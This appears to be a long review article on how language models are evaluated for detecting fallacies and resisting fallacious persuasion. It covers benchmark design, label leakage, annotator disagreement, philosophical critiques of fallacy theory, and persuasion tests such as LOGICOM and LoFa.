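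Papadopulos and colleagues avoided this problem by extracting patterns from LOGIC's training examples and testing them on separate ones. They used a Llama model to explain why each training example was fallacious, then used OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, to condense the examples and explanations into a few patterns for each type of fallacy, such as "Asserting P is true because it has not been disproven". Including these patterns in o4-mini's instructions raised its accuracy on LOGIC from 61.7% to 72.2%, and adding similar examples with explanations raised it to 74.2%.

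The patterns helped less on other kinds of text. On a set of 105 Reddit comments, accuracy rose from 82.8% to 84.7%, a difference of about two comments. On US election debates, accuracy fell from 67.3% to 65.5%, but macro-F1 rose from 0.508 to 0.563 because the model got better at the rarer types while getting worse at some of the common ones.

Some of the remaining errors are arguable. In one LOGIC example, a doctor defends a treatment by saying that his department has used it for years and been satisfied with the results. The answer key lists this as an irrelevant authority. The model's first choice was an appeal to popularity, which Papadopulos and colleagues also considered plausible.

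None of these benchmarks or experiments has published results for the leading models of late 2026. ArgBench came out in April 2026, but its only closed model is GPT-4.1, from 2025. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which labelled the climate texts in the ForEx experiment, are also from 2025. Current models may well score higher, but that would be little evidence that they recognise fallacies better if the test itself reveals the answers.

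### The Honda argument

*Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), from the Touché series of competitions on computational argumentation, describes a task built on Reddit comments, with eight types of fallacy. Its sample entry comes from a discussion of which used car to buy. A commenter says that a friend's Honda died at 80,000 miles and that the transmission in their own Honda failed twice, so the brand is overrated. Two cars are too few to judge a brand by, and the answer key labels the comment a hasty generalisation.

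Entrants could use two rewritten versions of each comment. The "base" text fills in missing context, for example by changing "Civic" to "Honda Civic", so that the comment makes sense on its own. The "enhanced" text was rewritten further, with knowledge of the correct label, to make the fallacy more explicit.

| | Base text | Enhanced text |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | Two Hondas that broke down | The same two Hondas, now "all the proof anyone needs" |
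| **Conclusion** | Honda is unreliable and overrated | Every Honda ever made is unreliable and nobody should buy one |

The reasonable arguments in the test are harder to distinguish from fallacies than SMARTYPAT's harmless web sentences, because Touché selected each one for its resemblance to a particular fallacy. For instance, an argument that resembles an appeal to the wrong authority cites someone who is in a position to know, so a model can't succeed by flagging every argument that mentions an expert.

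The table gives macro-F1 scores from the published Touché (2026) results. Besides the best system for each task, it shows RoBERTa-large, a small language model that one team trained for the task, and a "bag-of-words" classifier. A dash means there was no such entry.

| | Detection, base | Detection, enhanced | Type, base | Type, enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best system | 0.807 | 0.957 | 0.859 | 0.991 |
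| RoBERTa-large | 0.737 | 0.927 | 0.661 | 0.947 |
| Bag of words | – | 0.884 | – | 0.954 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.460 | 0.438 | 0.050 | 0.045 |

A bag-of-words classifier uses only how often each word appears in a text, so it treats "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" as identical. During training it learns how strongly each word is associated with each label, and it then adds up those associations to classify a text. It cannot work out whether two cars are enough to judge a brand by. If it can still detect 89% of the fallacies and name 95% of the types, word counts alone must be enough to identify most of them.

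The Honda comment shows how this can happen. Someone who wants to make the label "hasty generalisation" obvious will write things like "every single Honda ever made". If similar phrases appear in other comments with that label, a classifier can learn them. Researchers call this label leakage, meaning that information about the answer has got into the question. Answers leaked through the word "not" in much the same way in the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, but by accident. Touché added the enhanced text on purpose to make a difficult task more manageable, and ranks the two versions separately.

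Clearer text might also help a system that actually follows the argument, so leakage may not explain the whole improvement. But the rewrite also made the Honda comment's claim much stronger. The original commenter says that every Honda they have been around was a headache, while the enhanced version says that every Honda ever made is unreliable. That is a worse argument, so its fault is easier to recognise. Enhancing a new comment also requires already knowing the answer. The base score of 0.807 is therefore the better guide to how such a system would perform in practice.

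Even on base text, the wording may contain clues to the answer. Touché lists no bag-of-words score for base text, which would have been the simplest way to check.

On base text, the organisers' baseline, a language model that Touché doesn't name, flagged 77.4% of the fallacious arguments but also raised false alarms on 77.1% of the reasonable ones, so its verdicts were almost useless for telling them apart. When asked for the type of fallacy, it nearly always answered "slippery slope". Other models did better without the enhanced text. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, for example, found 65% of the fallacies and flagged 18% of the reasonable arguments.

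### Recognising a pattern without judging it

Touché's lookalike arguments are unusual. In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) had two people examine 183 supposedly reasonable texts from CoCoLoFa, MAFALDA and two other datasets. Only three correctly used an argument scheme that also appears in one of the fallacies. Many of the rest were bare opinions, fragments or off-topic remarks. A model can label such texts as non-fallacious without being able to tell a good appeal to expert opinion from a bad one.

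The researchers suspected that models learn to recognise the scheme and never check whether the argument uses it properly. To test this, they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write two reasonable arguments for each fallacious comment, on the same topic and of similar length. One used the same scheme correctly and the other used a different scheme. For example, if the original comment cited a talk-show host on climate change, the first argument might cite a climatologist and the second might argue from the consequences of a policy.

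A classifier trained on CoCoLoFa flagged only 16.6% of that dataset's own reasonable comments as fallacious, but 58.9% of the new arguments that used the original scheme correctly. The fact that Gemini wrote the new arguments might explain the higher rate, but not the classifier's choice of labels. It gave the original fallacy's label to same-scheme arguments 41 percentage points more often than to different-scheme ones, and it labelled different-scheme arguments with the fallacy that matched their own scheme 85.9% of the time. The classifier had learned to recognise appeals to authority, for instance, but not to tell whether the authority was a good one.

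The labels the classifier chose are stronger evidence than the overall share of these generated texts it flagged. It flagged 93.5% of the different-scheme arguments, but a later check could confirm only 77.5% of those arguments as reasonable, so some of the flags may have been correct. Singh and colleagues found the same pattern of labels in three language models that had not trained on the benchmarks. They also found excessive, though less severe, flagging on Touché's lookalikes.

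An extracted pattern such as "Because many people believe X, X must be true" helps a model name an appeal to popularity. It doesn't help the model judge when popularity is good evidence, as it might be for the quality of a restaurant but not for the truth of a mathematical theorem.

Models' answers also depend on how the question is phrased. In an earlier paper, Singh collected 150 fallacious and 150 reasonable arguments, mostly from Reddit, and chose many of the reasonable ones because they contained suspicious-looking phrases such as "experts say" and "therefore". Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model from 2024, flagged 18.7% of the reasonable arguments as fallacious when the instructions asked it to choose between "VALID" and "FALLACY" and briefly explained both. It flagged 74% when asked simply whether the argument had a logical fallacy. A smaller Llama model went from 9.3% to 54%. Both prompts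 used the same arguments, so none of these figures measures a model's ability alone.

Training can make models less likely to mistake reasonable arguments for fallacies. A small model trained only on CoCoLoFa flagged 64% of Singh's reasonable arguments as fallacious, including one that said the speaker should go to the gym more because studies show exercise is good for the heart. Singh then added 703 pairs of similar arguments to the training data, each with one reasonable and one fallacious member, and false alarms fell to 26.7%. The score on CoCoLoFa's own test set rose only from 86.2% to 86.6%, so that benchmark alone would have shown almost none of the improvement.

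### When few arguments are fallacious

About half the arguments in Touché's test set are fallacious, but the share can be much lower in political debates. *Overview of MM-ArgFallacy2025 on Multimodal Argumentative Fallacy Detection and Classification* (Mancini, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition whose test set came from the two US presidential debates of 2024. The test set had 229 fallacious sentences and 1,946 others.

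The best text-only F1 for detecting fallacies was 0.277, from one of the organisers' baselines. The best team reached 0.253. The overview also gives a score of 0.34, but one team achieved that on the validation data it used while developing its system. For naming the type of fallacy, the best team reached a macro-F1 of 0.486. Most entrants used small models such as RoBERTa, which dates from 2019, so these results are weak evidence of how well current systems perform.

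The detection scores are F1 for the fallacious sentences alone, and the equivalent figure for Touché's best base-text system is 0.800. Much of the gap arises because fallacies are rarer in the debates. A program that flags every sentence would score 0.66 on Touché's test set but 0.19 on the debates. If Touché's best system caught the same share of fallacies in the debates and raised false alarms at the same rate, its F1 would drop to about 0.49.

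The debates are also harder to judge. Many fallacies run over several sentences, but the systems had to label each sentence separately. One example in the "slogan" category is just "We have to practice what we preach." The two expert annotators agreed only moderately. The team that was best at naming fallacy types scored lower with text and audio (0.461) than with text alone (0.486).

The effect of rare fallacies on the people who use a detector is easiest to see in a calculation. Touché's best system on base text caught 78.3% of the fallacies and flagged 16.9% of the reasonable arguments. If *b* is the share of arguments that are fallacious, the share of its flags that are correct is

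precision = 0.783*b* / (0.783*b* + 0.169(1 − *b*)).

The table applies this to 1,000 arguments.

| Fallacious arguments | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 392 | 85 | 82% |
| 100 | 78 | 152 | 34% |
| 20 | 16 | 166 | 9% |

The system is equally good in all three rows. With 500 fallacies, its warnings are usually right. With 100, about two warnings in three are wrong, and with 20, about ten in eleven are. Touché chose reasonable arguments that look like fallacies, so the false-alarm rate might be lower on ordinary conversation. But the classifier trained on CoCoLoFa had almost the same rate, 16.6%, on reasonable comments that had not been chosen to resemble fallacies.

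The results are worse for Llama 3.3 70B with the simply worded question. It caught all of Singh's fallacies but also flagged 74% of the reasonable arguments. Among 1,000 arguments with 100 fallacies, it would raise 666 false alarms, so only 13% of its warnings would be correct. Touché's best system would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 16.9% to about 2%, without missing any more fallacies, for 80% of its warnings to be correct on the same mix of arguments.

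## Is there a right answer to whether something is a fallacy?

Scoring a model against an answer key is fair only if each text has one correct label. Philosophers have disputed that assumption about informal fallacies for more than fifty years.

### From invalid arguments to critical questions

The Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin started the modern dispute with his book *Fallacies* (1970). He complained that textbooks kept copying the same short list of fallacies, with the same artificial examples, and had no theory of what was wrong with these arguments. The textbooks defined a fallacy as an argument that seems valid but isn't. This definition doesn't fit their own list, because begging the question is valid. It also covers too much, since it's invalid but sensible to conclude that a shop will be closed next Sunday because it was closed on the last thirty.

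According to *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious* (Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci, 2015), most theorists of argument have dropped the idea that fallacies are simply invalid arguments, although popular guides to critical thinking still use it. The philosopher Douglas Walton developed one of the main alternatives, which treats many traditional fallacies as bad uses of acceptable argument schemes. The scheme for expert opinion is roughly, "This person is an expert on the subject and says that the claim is true, so it is plausible that the claim is true." The conclusion stands until somebody asks a critical question that the arguer can't answer, such as whether the person is an expert in the right field, how good their track record is, or whether other experts agree.

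On this account, an arguer commits a fallacy by presenting a provisional argument as if it settled the matter. But a short text rarely contains the answers to the critical questions, so an annotator must look them up or guess.

### The fallacy fork

Boudry and colleagues think the problem goes deeper, and describe it as a dilemma they call the Fallacy Fork. Defined strictly, the fallacy *post hoc ergo propter hoc* is the inference "B followed A, so A must have caused B." This is plainly invalid, but hardly anyone argues that way. Even people who credit a homeopathic pill with curing their cold don't assume that every event was caused by whatever came before it.

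A looser definition, "B followed A, so A probably caused B," fits many real arguments, but many of these are reasonable. Someone who eats a wild mushroom and feels sick a few hours later has good grounds to blame the mushroom. The argument that a homeopathic pill cured a cold has the same form, but it is worse because a homeopathic dilution has no known way to cure a cold, whereas mushrooms often contain toxins. Judging these arguments therefore requires knowledge that isn't in their form.

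The same thing happens with *ad hominem* arguments. Few people claim that a medical researcher's results must be false because a drug company pays her, but many rightly suggest reading those results with extra care. Boudry and colleagues conclude that people can't dismiss an argument by naming a fallacy without examining the argument's content.

Fallacy datasets involve the same choice. Labels on quiz examples are easy to defend because the examples are close to the strict definition. Labelling real Reddit comments depends much more on the annotator's judgement.

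### Replies to the dilemma

One objection is that clear fallacies exist even if some cases are borderline. The American neurologist Steven Novella compared the critics to people who have seen twilight and decided that night and day don't exist. Boudry (2018), in *Playing Fallacy “Gotcha!”*, answered that the textbook definitions describe clear fallacies, the "night" in this comparison, but that real conversation is mostly twilight. This is a claim about how often clear fallacies occur, and the 2015 paper supports it with well-chosen cases rather than a count. A count would require agreement on which arguments are fallacies, and that is what the two sides dispute.

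Other critics say that some fallacies are both clear-cut and common, such as circular reasoning and the straw man, which misrepresents an opponent's position to make it easier to attack. Boudry replies that some circularity is harmless, as when dictionaries define words using other words, though he concedes that dictionaries don't offer arguments. The straw man is a better candidate, because whether someone has distorted an opponent's view depends on what the opponent said, and a dataset can include the opponent's earlier post.

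Pragma-dialectics, a Dutch school of argumentation theory, defines a fallacy as a move that hinders the settling of a disagreement, rather than by its form. Boudry and colleagues object that many real arguments have another purpose. Candidates in a presidential debate want to win over the audience, not to settle anything with each other, so by this definition most of their moves would be fallacies, including reasonable ones. The competition described by Mancini and colleagues took its test sentences from such debates.

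Hinton and Wagemans (2025) propose a procedure in which the analyst first identifies the type of argument and then separately assesses whether the argument is good. This would suit fallacy datasets, whose single labels combine the two steps. The classifier that Singh and colleagues trained on CoCoLoFa had learned only to identify the type of argument.

In *Why Fallacies Don't Exist (except in textbooks)*, Boudry (2026) now calls himself a "fallacy apostate". The 2015 paper gives milder practical advice, which is to treat a suspected fallacy as a reason to ask the arguer to explain further, for example why a researcher's funding should matter in this case. The dilemma still allows that some arguments are bad, such as "The baker's a Capricorn", but it undermines the idea that an annotator can find them by matching texts to definitions.

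### How much should an expert's word count?

If the same scheme can be strong or weak, the next step is to measure how strong it is. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford (2007) did this with Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a belief when new evidence arrives. For an appeal to authority, the evidence is that a source affirms a claim. The rule is

belief after = *p* × *t* / (*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*),

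where *p* is the listener's belief in the claim beforehand, *t* is how often the source affirms true claims, and *f* is how often it affirms false ones. Suppose the listener starts undecided, at 0.5, and hears the claim from one of two sources.

| | Good source | Poor source |
|---|---|---|
| Affirms true claims | 90% of the time | 55% of the time |
| Affirms false claims | 20% of the time | 45% of the time |
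| Listener's belief before | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Listener's belief after | 0.82 | 0.55 |

If the good source makes the claim, the probability that it is true is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82. For the poor source, it is 0.275 / (0.275 + 0.225), or 0.55. Both arguments have the form "The source says so, so it's true" and could use identical words, but the first is good evidence and the second is nearly worthless because of facts about the sources that aren't in the text.

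The listener's starting belief also matters. If the listener gives a surprising claim a probability of only 0.01, the good source raises it to about 0.04. Two annotators who trust the source equally and reason perfectly can therefore disagree about the argument if one finds the claim plausible and the other finds it outlandish.

The method also works for arguments from ignorance, which treat a lack of evidence for a claim as evidence against it. Boudry and colleagues compare two examples. Sceptics doubted stories of satanic cults that sacrificed babies because nobody had found any trace of the cults. Creationists doubt evolution because of gaps in the fossil record. The two arguments differ in how likely the missing evidence would be if the claim were true. Real cults would almost certainly have left bodies or missing children. But few animals become fossils, so the fossil record would have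 gaps even if evolution is true.

Hahn and Oaksford's experiments suggest that people can tell strong versions of a so-called fallacy from weak ones, roughly as the theorem requires. But the theorem produces a degree of belief, and the labels in a dataset have to be yes or no. Somebody has to decide whether an argument that moves a listener from 0.50 to 0.60 is a weak argument or a fallacy. Boudry's online essay *The Fallacy Fallacy*, published in Persuasion, makes the same point without the mathematics, arguing that strong and weak arguments nearly always lie on a continuum. No one knows the real values of *t* and *f* for the average Reddit comment either, so the calculation is more useful for explaining why annotators disagree than for deciding who is right.

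### MAFALDA: several right answers

Most dataset makers remove disagreement over labels by voting or by discussing each case until one label is left. *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023) instead accepts every defensible label when there is more than one. The team collected English texts from four older datasets, discarded the old labels and relabelled 200 texts using 23 types of fallacy. Five researchers discussed every suspected fallacy, which took 130 hours of work in total.

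One text predicts that a candidate will win the next New Hampshire primary because he won the last one. A reader who thinks the two results are unrelated might call this false causality. Another might think that the first win does help but that other factors matter too, and call it causal oversimplification. The answer key counts both labels as correct. It has 268 accepted labels for 203 marked passages, and "no fallacy" is an accepted label for 14 of those passages.

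The scoring rule compares passages as well as labels. Suppose a text has four sentences of equal length.

| Sentences | Accepted labels | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | False causality, or causal oversimplification | False causality, in sentence 1 only |
| 3 | None | Slippery slope |
| 4 | *Ad hominem*, or no fallacy | None |

Precision is the average score of the passages that the model marked. Each passage's score is the fraction of it that overlaps with a passage in the key, if the label is an accepted one. Sentence 1 scores 1 and sentence 3 scores 0, so precision is 0.5. Recall is the average fraction of each passage in the key that the model found. The model found half of the first passage, and sentence 4 doesn't count because "no fallacy" was acceptable there, so recall is also 0.5, and so is F1. If the model had marked sentence 4 as *ad hominem*, its precision would have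 risen to 0.67.

MAFALDA's definition of a fallacy still faces the dilemma. Helwe and colleagues take the strict option and define a fallacy as an argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion. Yet they count as valid the argument that people should wear masks on public transport in a pandemic because they could otherwise get infected. This argument is sensible, but its premise doesn't entail its conclusion. They also list circular reasoning as a fallacy, although its conclusion does follow from its premises. In practice, the annotators used a looser standard than the paper's definition.

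Four volunteers, most of them data scientists or doctoral students in computer science, labelled 20 of the texts. The table compares their average F1 with that of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022.

| | Volunteers, 20 texts | GPT-3.5, same 20 texts | GPT-3.5, all 200 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallacy or no fallacy | 0.749 | 0.338 | 0.627 |
| Broad category (emotion, logic or credibility) | 0.352 | 0.095 | 0.201 |
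| Exact type | 0.186 | 0.034 | 0.138 |

On the same 20 texts, the volunteers scored 0.186 for identifying the exact type of fallacy and the model scored 0.034. The model's score of 0.138 comes from a different set of texts, so it isn't directly comparable with the volunteers' score. The volunteers' score is also not the limit of human ability, since they had to distinguish 23 categories and some needed up to four hours for 20 texts.

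Helwe and colleagues also used each volunteer's answers in turn as the answer key. The other volunteers then scored between 0.093 and 0.144 on average for the exact type of fallacy, so people agreed with the published key more than with one another. The researchers take this as a sign of the key's quality. Some of the higher agreement may come from the published key allowing several labels, which makes it easier to match.

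### FadeIT: two answer keys

Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli (2025), in *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation*, instead kept a complete set of labels from each of two experts. The experts marked 1,440 Italian Twitter posts about migration, climate change and public health, using 20 types of fallacy. They worked in five rounds and met after each one to compare answers. They corrected slips of attention but kept real differences of interpretation.

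In one post about an American study of a fast-spreading mutation, both experts marked an appeal to authority and some vagueness. One also marked a hasty generalisation and an unsupported claim. The other marked neither, but labelled part of the same passage "doubt", meaning an attempt to question someone's credibility.

Ramponi and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. After all the discussion, the coefficient was 0.62 for which passages to mark and 0.54 for which labels to give them. It varied a lot between types of fallacy.

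| Type | Agreement on labels |
|---|---|
| Doubt | 0.71 |
| Slogan | 0.71 |
| *Ad hominem* | 0.67 |
| Hasty generalisation | 0.50 |
| Vagueness | 0.37 |
| Cherry picking | 0.34 |

Annotators can often recognise slogans and doubt from the wording, because slogans are often hashtags and doubt is often expressed as a rhetorical question. To spot cherry picking, which means selecting only the evidence that suits a conclusion, they have to know what evidence the writer left out. But the need for outside knowledge can't explain all the disagreement, because the experts also often disagreed about loaded language (0.44), which is purely a matter of wording.

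The two datasets differ in what can be labelled a fallacy. Helwe and colleagues exclude slogans such as "America first!" because they aren't arguments. The Italian dataset includes loaded language, which makes up 22% of its labels. A high score on that dataset may therefore reflect skill at recognising emotional wording more than skill at judging reasoning.

*FadeIT at EVALITA 2026* (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2026) describes a competition based on the Italian posts. Seven teams entered 25 sets of results. Systems could learn from 1,152 posts and had to label the other 288, either by just naming the fallacies in each post or by marking where they were as well. The organisers scored every entry separately against each of the two experts' labels, then averaged the scores.

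They ranked the first task by micro-F1, which pools the answers for all categories, so that common types count for more than rare ones.

| Team's best entry | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| TiGRO | **0.564** | 0.334 |
| MALTO | 0.546 | 0.326 |
| UNICA | 0.497 | **0.368** |

TiGRO and MALTO trained small language models on the posts. UNICA gave an OpenAI model from the GPT-5 family a few similar examples with each post. UNICA came first by macro-F1 because it did better on rare types of fallacy, for which the small models had few training examples.

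The ranking on the second task also depended on the scoring rule. Under the official rule, which gives half credit for naming a fallacy's broader family instead of its exact type, PuDy won with 0.509 and TiGRO's best entry scored 0.450. When only exact types earned credit, TiGRO scored higher than PuDy, 0.421 to 0.320.

### What would a perfect reasoner score?

A perfect reasoner would not score 100% on a test with contested labels. In a yes-or-no test of 200 arguments, for example, 40 might be so unclear that equally good experts split evenly over them, but the answer key would still give one verdict for each. A perfect reasoner would get the 160 clear arguments right and, on average, half of the unclear ones, for an average score of 90%. The scores of two perfect reasoners would also differ by 3 points or more about one time in five, purely from luck on the unclear arguments. A model that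 scored 97% would almost certainly have learned something besides good reasoning, such as the habits of the people who wrote the key.

Using two answer keys, one from each expert, shows the disagreement but doesn't remove the limit it puts on scores. Suppose each expert gives 100 labels and 60 of them are the same. Each expert's F1 against the other is then 0.60. A perfect reasoner who differs from both experts as much as they differ from each other would also score 0.60. A single set of answers can score at most 0.83, by including all 140 labels that either expert gave. This rewards a system for predicting what either expert might object to, even where their readings conflict. If each set of answers counted only against the matching key, a system could score higher still by producing a separate set for each expert, as the organisers' own baselines do, but it would then be imitating two people.

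The figure of 60 shared labels is invented. Neither paper reports one expert's F1 score against the other's labels, and the agreement coefficient can't be converted into an F1 score, so it is unclear whether TiGRO's F1 of 0.564 is close to expert level or far below it.

Small gaps between systems need similar care. In the original experiments on the Italian posts, the best system for naming the fallacies in a post scored 0.411 against one expert and 0.476 against the other. This 6.5-point difference is more than three times the gap between TiGRO and MALTO. The two teams wouldn't necessarily swap places under a stricter or more generous key, because it may lower or raise all systems' scores together. But a two-point lead is convincing only if it holds against each expert separately and under more than one scoring rule. UNICA's rise from third of these teams to first shows how easily a lead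 can fail that test. The 41-point gap between MAFALDA's volunteers and GPT-3.5 in telling fallacies from other text is much harder to explain by contested labels, even with only 20 texts.

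## Does a model that can name a fallacy also withstand one?

The question "Does this text contain a fallacy?" tells a model what to look for, a hint nobody gives in ordinary conversation. Suppose a user writes, "The baker's a Capricorn, so the bakery will be shut tomorrow. Where else can I get bread?" A model that would label the fallacy correctly in a quiz might direct the user to another shop without questioning the argument.

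A model may also point out a fallacy and still accept its conclusion a few messages later. Or it may keep its answer because it has high confidence in the fact, without identifying any flaw in the argument against it.

### Debates with no right answer

*How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues, 2023) introduced LOGICOM, an early test of this kind built from 100 debate topics in the New York Times. Each topic had two opposing claims, such as that declawing a cat should be legal and that it should be illegal. GPT-3.5 acted as the persuader, arguing for each claim in turn for up to ten rounds, and either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 replied. The persuader argued unaided in one condition, and in another a helper model rewrote its arguments to include fallacies.

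GPT-3.5 agreed with 29% of the claims when the persuader worked alone and 37% when it had a helper that used fallacies. GPT-4 agreed with 37% and 67%. (The paper's summary reports increases of 41% and 69%, but these averages give about 28% and 81%.) A helper instructed to argue fairly persuaded GPT-4 less often. In 28% of cases, GPT-4 accepted a claim with the fallacious helper but rejected it with the fair one, while the reverse happened in less than 1%.

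Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) object in *Truth or Sophistry?* that a changed opinion on a contested topic is not an error. If a model starts to support a longer school day, it may only have moved from one defensible view to another.

That is true of any single debate, but LOGICOM's paired claims allow a partial answer. Agreeing with 67% of 200 claims means 134 agreements across 100 pairs, so GPT-4 must have agreed with both sides of at least 34 topics. The claims that declawing should be legal and that it should be illegal can't both be right, so at least one agreement in each of those pairs was a mistake. The count doesn't show which one, or whether a fallacy caused it. It also relies on the moderator, another language model, which sometimes misreported the final position.

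### LoFa: questions with known answers

Shen and colleagues designed their own test, LoFa, around 1,952 factual questions. For each question, language models wrote arguments for a wrong answer, using ten types of fallacy. A trial has three steps:

1. The researchers ask a question, such as which element is the most abundant in the Earth's crust. The trial continues only if the model gives the right answer, oxygen.
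2. They state the false claim, that it is silicon, without any argument. If the model accepts it, the trial ends.
3. They present up to three arguments for silicon, all with the same type of fallacy, and repeat the question after each one. The trial ends if the model switches to the wrong answer.

The two checks exclude questions the model can't answer and questions on which it would agree with anything. The resistance score after *k* arguments is

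resistance = questions not answered wrongly after argument *k* / questions that passed both checks.

Suppose a model answers 850 of 1,000 questions correctly but accepts a false claim stated without an argument on 100 of those, leaving 750. If it has still given no wrong answer to 600 of the 750 after the third argument, its resistance is 600/750, or 0.80.

The score counts "don't know" as "not answered wrongly". If the 600 responses consist of 540 right answers and 60 "don't knows", the model has kept only 72% of its right answers but still scores 0.80. In one published trial, GPT-3.5 correctly rejected the idea that people learn faster in their preferred learning style. It switched to "don't know" after one argument and gave a wrong answer only after the third, so it was counted as resisting for two rounds.

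The score also tests each model on a different set of questions. Suppose Model A passes the checks on 300 questions and resists on 270 of them, while Model B passes on 900 and resists on 765. Model A scores 0.90 and Model B scores 0.85, even though Model A accepted or failed to identify far more falsehoods before the arguments began.

The table gives resistance after three arguments for five of the ten fallacies, and the average for all ten. Each figure is an average over LoFa's four sets of questions, recalculated because some of the printed averages don't match the underlying scores. An equivocation changes the meaning of a word partway through an argument, and a red herring changes the subject.

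| | Equivocation | Straw man | Appeal to authority | Hasty generalisation | Red herring | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 44% | 59% | 66% | 69% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 45% | 72% | 79% | 82% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 29% | 57% | 80% | 85% | 89% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 59% | 40% | 76% | 75% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 78% | 67% | 88% | 91% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87% | 85% | 80% | 94% | 95% | 89% |

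All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and Shen and colleagues tested the OpenAI ones between May and July 2025. Larger Llama models resisted fallacies better on average, but the 70B model was worse against equivocation than the 8B one.

In one trial, Llama 3.1 70B identified a fallacy but was still persuaded by it. The model could correctly name Qatar as the host of the 2022 football World Cup. The persuader's arguments stretched the word "host" to cover Brazil's influence on the sport. The model replied that this was a redefinition, and the second argument even contained the word "equivocation". After the third, the model complimented the persuader on its "semantic pivots", conceded that Brazil was hosting "in a sense", and chose Brazil as its answer.

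### Bad logic or false evidence?

Shen and colleagues attribute a changed answer to the fallacy, because the model had already rejected the claim on its own. But the arguments can also contain invented evidence, because the researchers had DeepSeek R1 make up supporting facts that the models writing the arguments could use alongside true ones. For example, an appeal to authority about the Earth's crust cites an invented geologist whose team analysed 10,000 samples. Such a study would be a good reason to reconsider if it existed.

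Bayes' theorem shows how much such evidence could matter. A source that affirms true claims 90% of the time and false ones 20% of the time multiplies the odds in favour of a claim by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, which still leaves an outlandish claim unlikely. But if a listener starts by giving silicon a probability of 0.01 and three independent sources of this kind affirm it, the odds become 4.5³ × 0.01/0.99, or about 0.92, which is a probability of 0.48. A model that took three invented experts at face value could therefore reason correctly and still come close to changing its answer, because it had mistakenly trusted a stranger's citations.

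This would help explain an odd result on one of the four question sets, where GPT-4 resisted only 39% of the appeals to authority. Telling it to think step by step improved its resistance to most other fallacies by 7 to 13 points, but lowered its resistance to appeals to authority by about 2 points. Careful reasoning can expose an unsupported generalization from one desert to the whole of the Earth's crust, but it helps less against a made-up study, because the model can't look the study up.

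Testing the invented facts without a fallacy, and the fallacy with only true facts, would separate the causes. If a model resisted the invented facts alone 85% of the time and the full argument 80% of the time, the fallacy would account for only 5 of the 20 points lost. Simply repeating the false claim three times would show how much of the loss comes from persistence. LOGICOM has a similar problem, because the list of fallacies its helper could use included "false information".

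### Does distraction work best?

Shen and colleagues also conclude that models are most vulnerable to fallacies of "distraction and distortion" and more resistant to flaws in reasoning or evidence. The red herring, the plainest distraction on the list, doesn't fit this pattern. GPT-4 and DeepSeek V3 resisted it better than any other fallacy, and even the smallest Llama model withstood it 69% of the time.

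The conclusion also depends on how the fallacies are grouped. In its results, the paper counts appeals to authority as distractions, and false causes as flaws in reasoning, but an earlier list in the paper does the reverse.

| Average resistance | Distraction and distortion | Flaws in reasoning or evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, grouping used for the results | 80% | 88% |
| GPT-4, grouping in the earlier list | 85% | 84% |
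| Llama 3.1 405B, grouping used for the results | 69% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, grouping in the earlier list | 70% | 84% |

Moving two fallacies removes the difference for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek V3. It remains for the Llama models, mainly because they did so badly against equivocation and straw men. The scores support a narrower finding, which Shen and colleagues also report, that each family of models has its own weaknesses and that these stay much the same as the models get larger.

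### Noticing without being asked

LoFa records whether a model's answer changes, but not whether the model recognized the flaw in the argument. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, tested whether models recognize the flaw using ISFallacy, a set of about 50,000 social scenarios in Chinese. The team built the set from only 1,260 scenarios, which GPT-4 Turbo drafted and people corrected, by combining each one with five role relationships and eight personality traits.

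In one scenario, Anna wants a rare album that belongs to her friend Lynn. She offers a set of art books in exchange, adding that she has been having a hard time and that friends should help each other. The tested model plays Lynn. In the first stage, it replies to Anna. In the second, an interviewer playing a close friend asks Lynn whether she would swap the album, and then why. The model can then express doubts that it might have left out of its reply to Anna to keep it polite.

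GPT-4 Turbo then judges whether the model was aware of the fallacy. The model passes if it points out that there is a fallacy, names the type or explains what is wrong with the reasoning. The awareness rate is

awareness = aware cases / (all cases − indeterminate cases),

where the indeterminate cases are mostly refusals. If a model is aware in 190 of 520 cases and refuses in 20, its rate is 190/500, or 38%.

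| | Fallacies found when asked | Aware in first reply | Aware after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70% | 12% | 21% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 94% | 19% | 27% |
| GLM-4 | 59% | 14% | 32% |
| Llama 3 70B | 86% | 29% | 38% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 93% | 36% | 53% |

Niu and colleagues contrast an average F1 score of 88.5% for detecting fallacies with an average awareness of 34.2%. The published detection figures are consistent only with a test in which every text contained a fallacy, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The models found 81% of the fallacies on average, but this doesn't show that they could tell fallacies from reasonable arguments.

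The remaining gap is large, but part of it may come from the scenarios. Anna's hardship is arguably a fair reason to ask a friend for a favour. In another scenario, a manager wants experienced staff to handle the most complex problems because they did so more efficiently on earlier projects. The answer key lists this as a faulty generalisation, but many people would call it sensible planning. A model that doesn't object in such cases is not clearly making a mistake.

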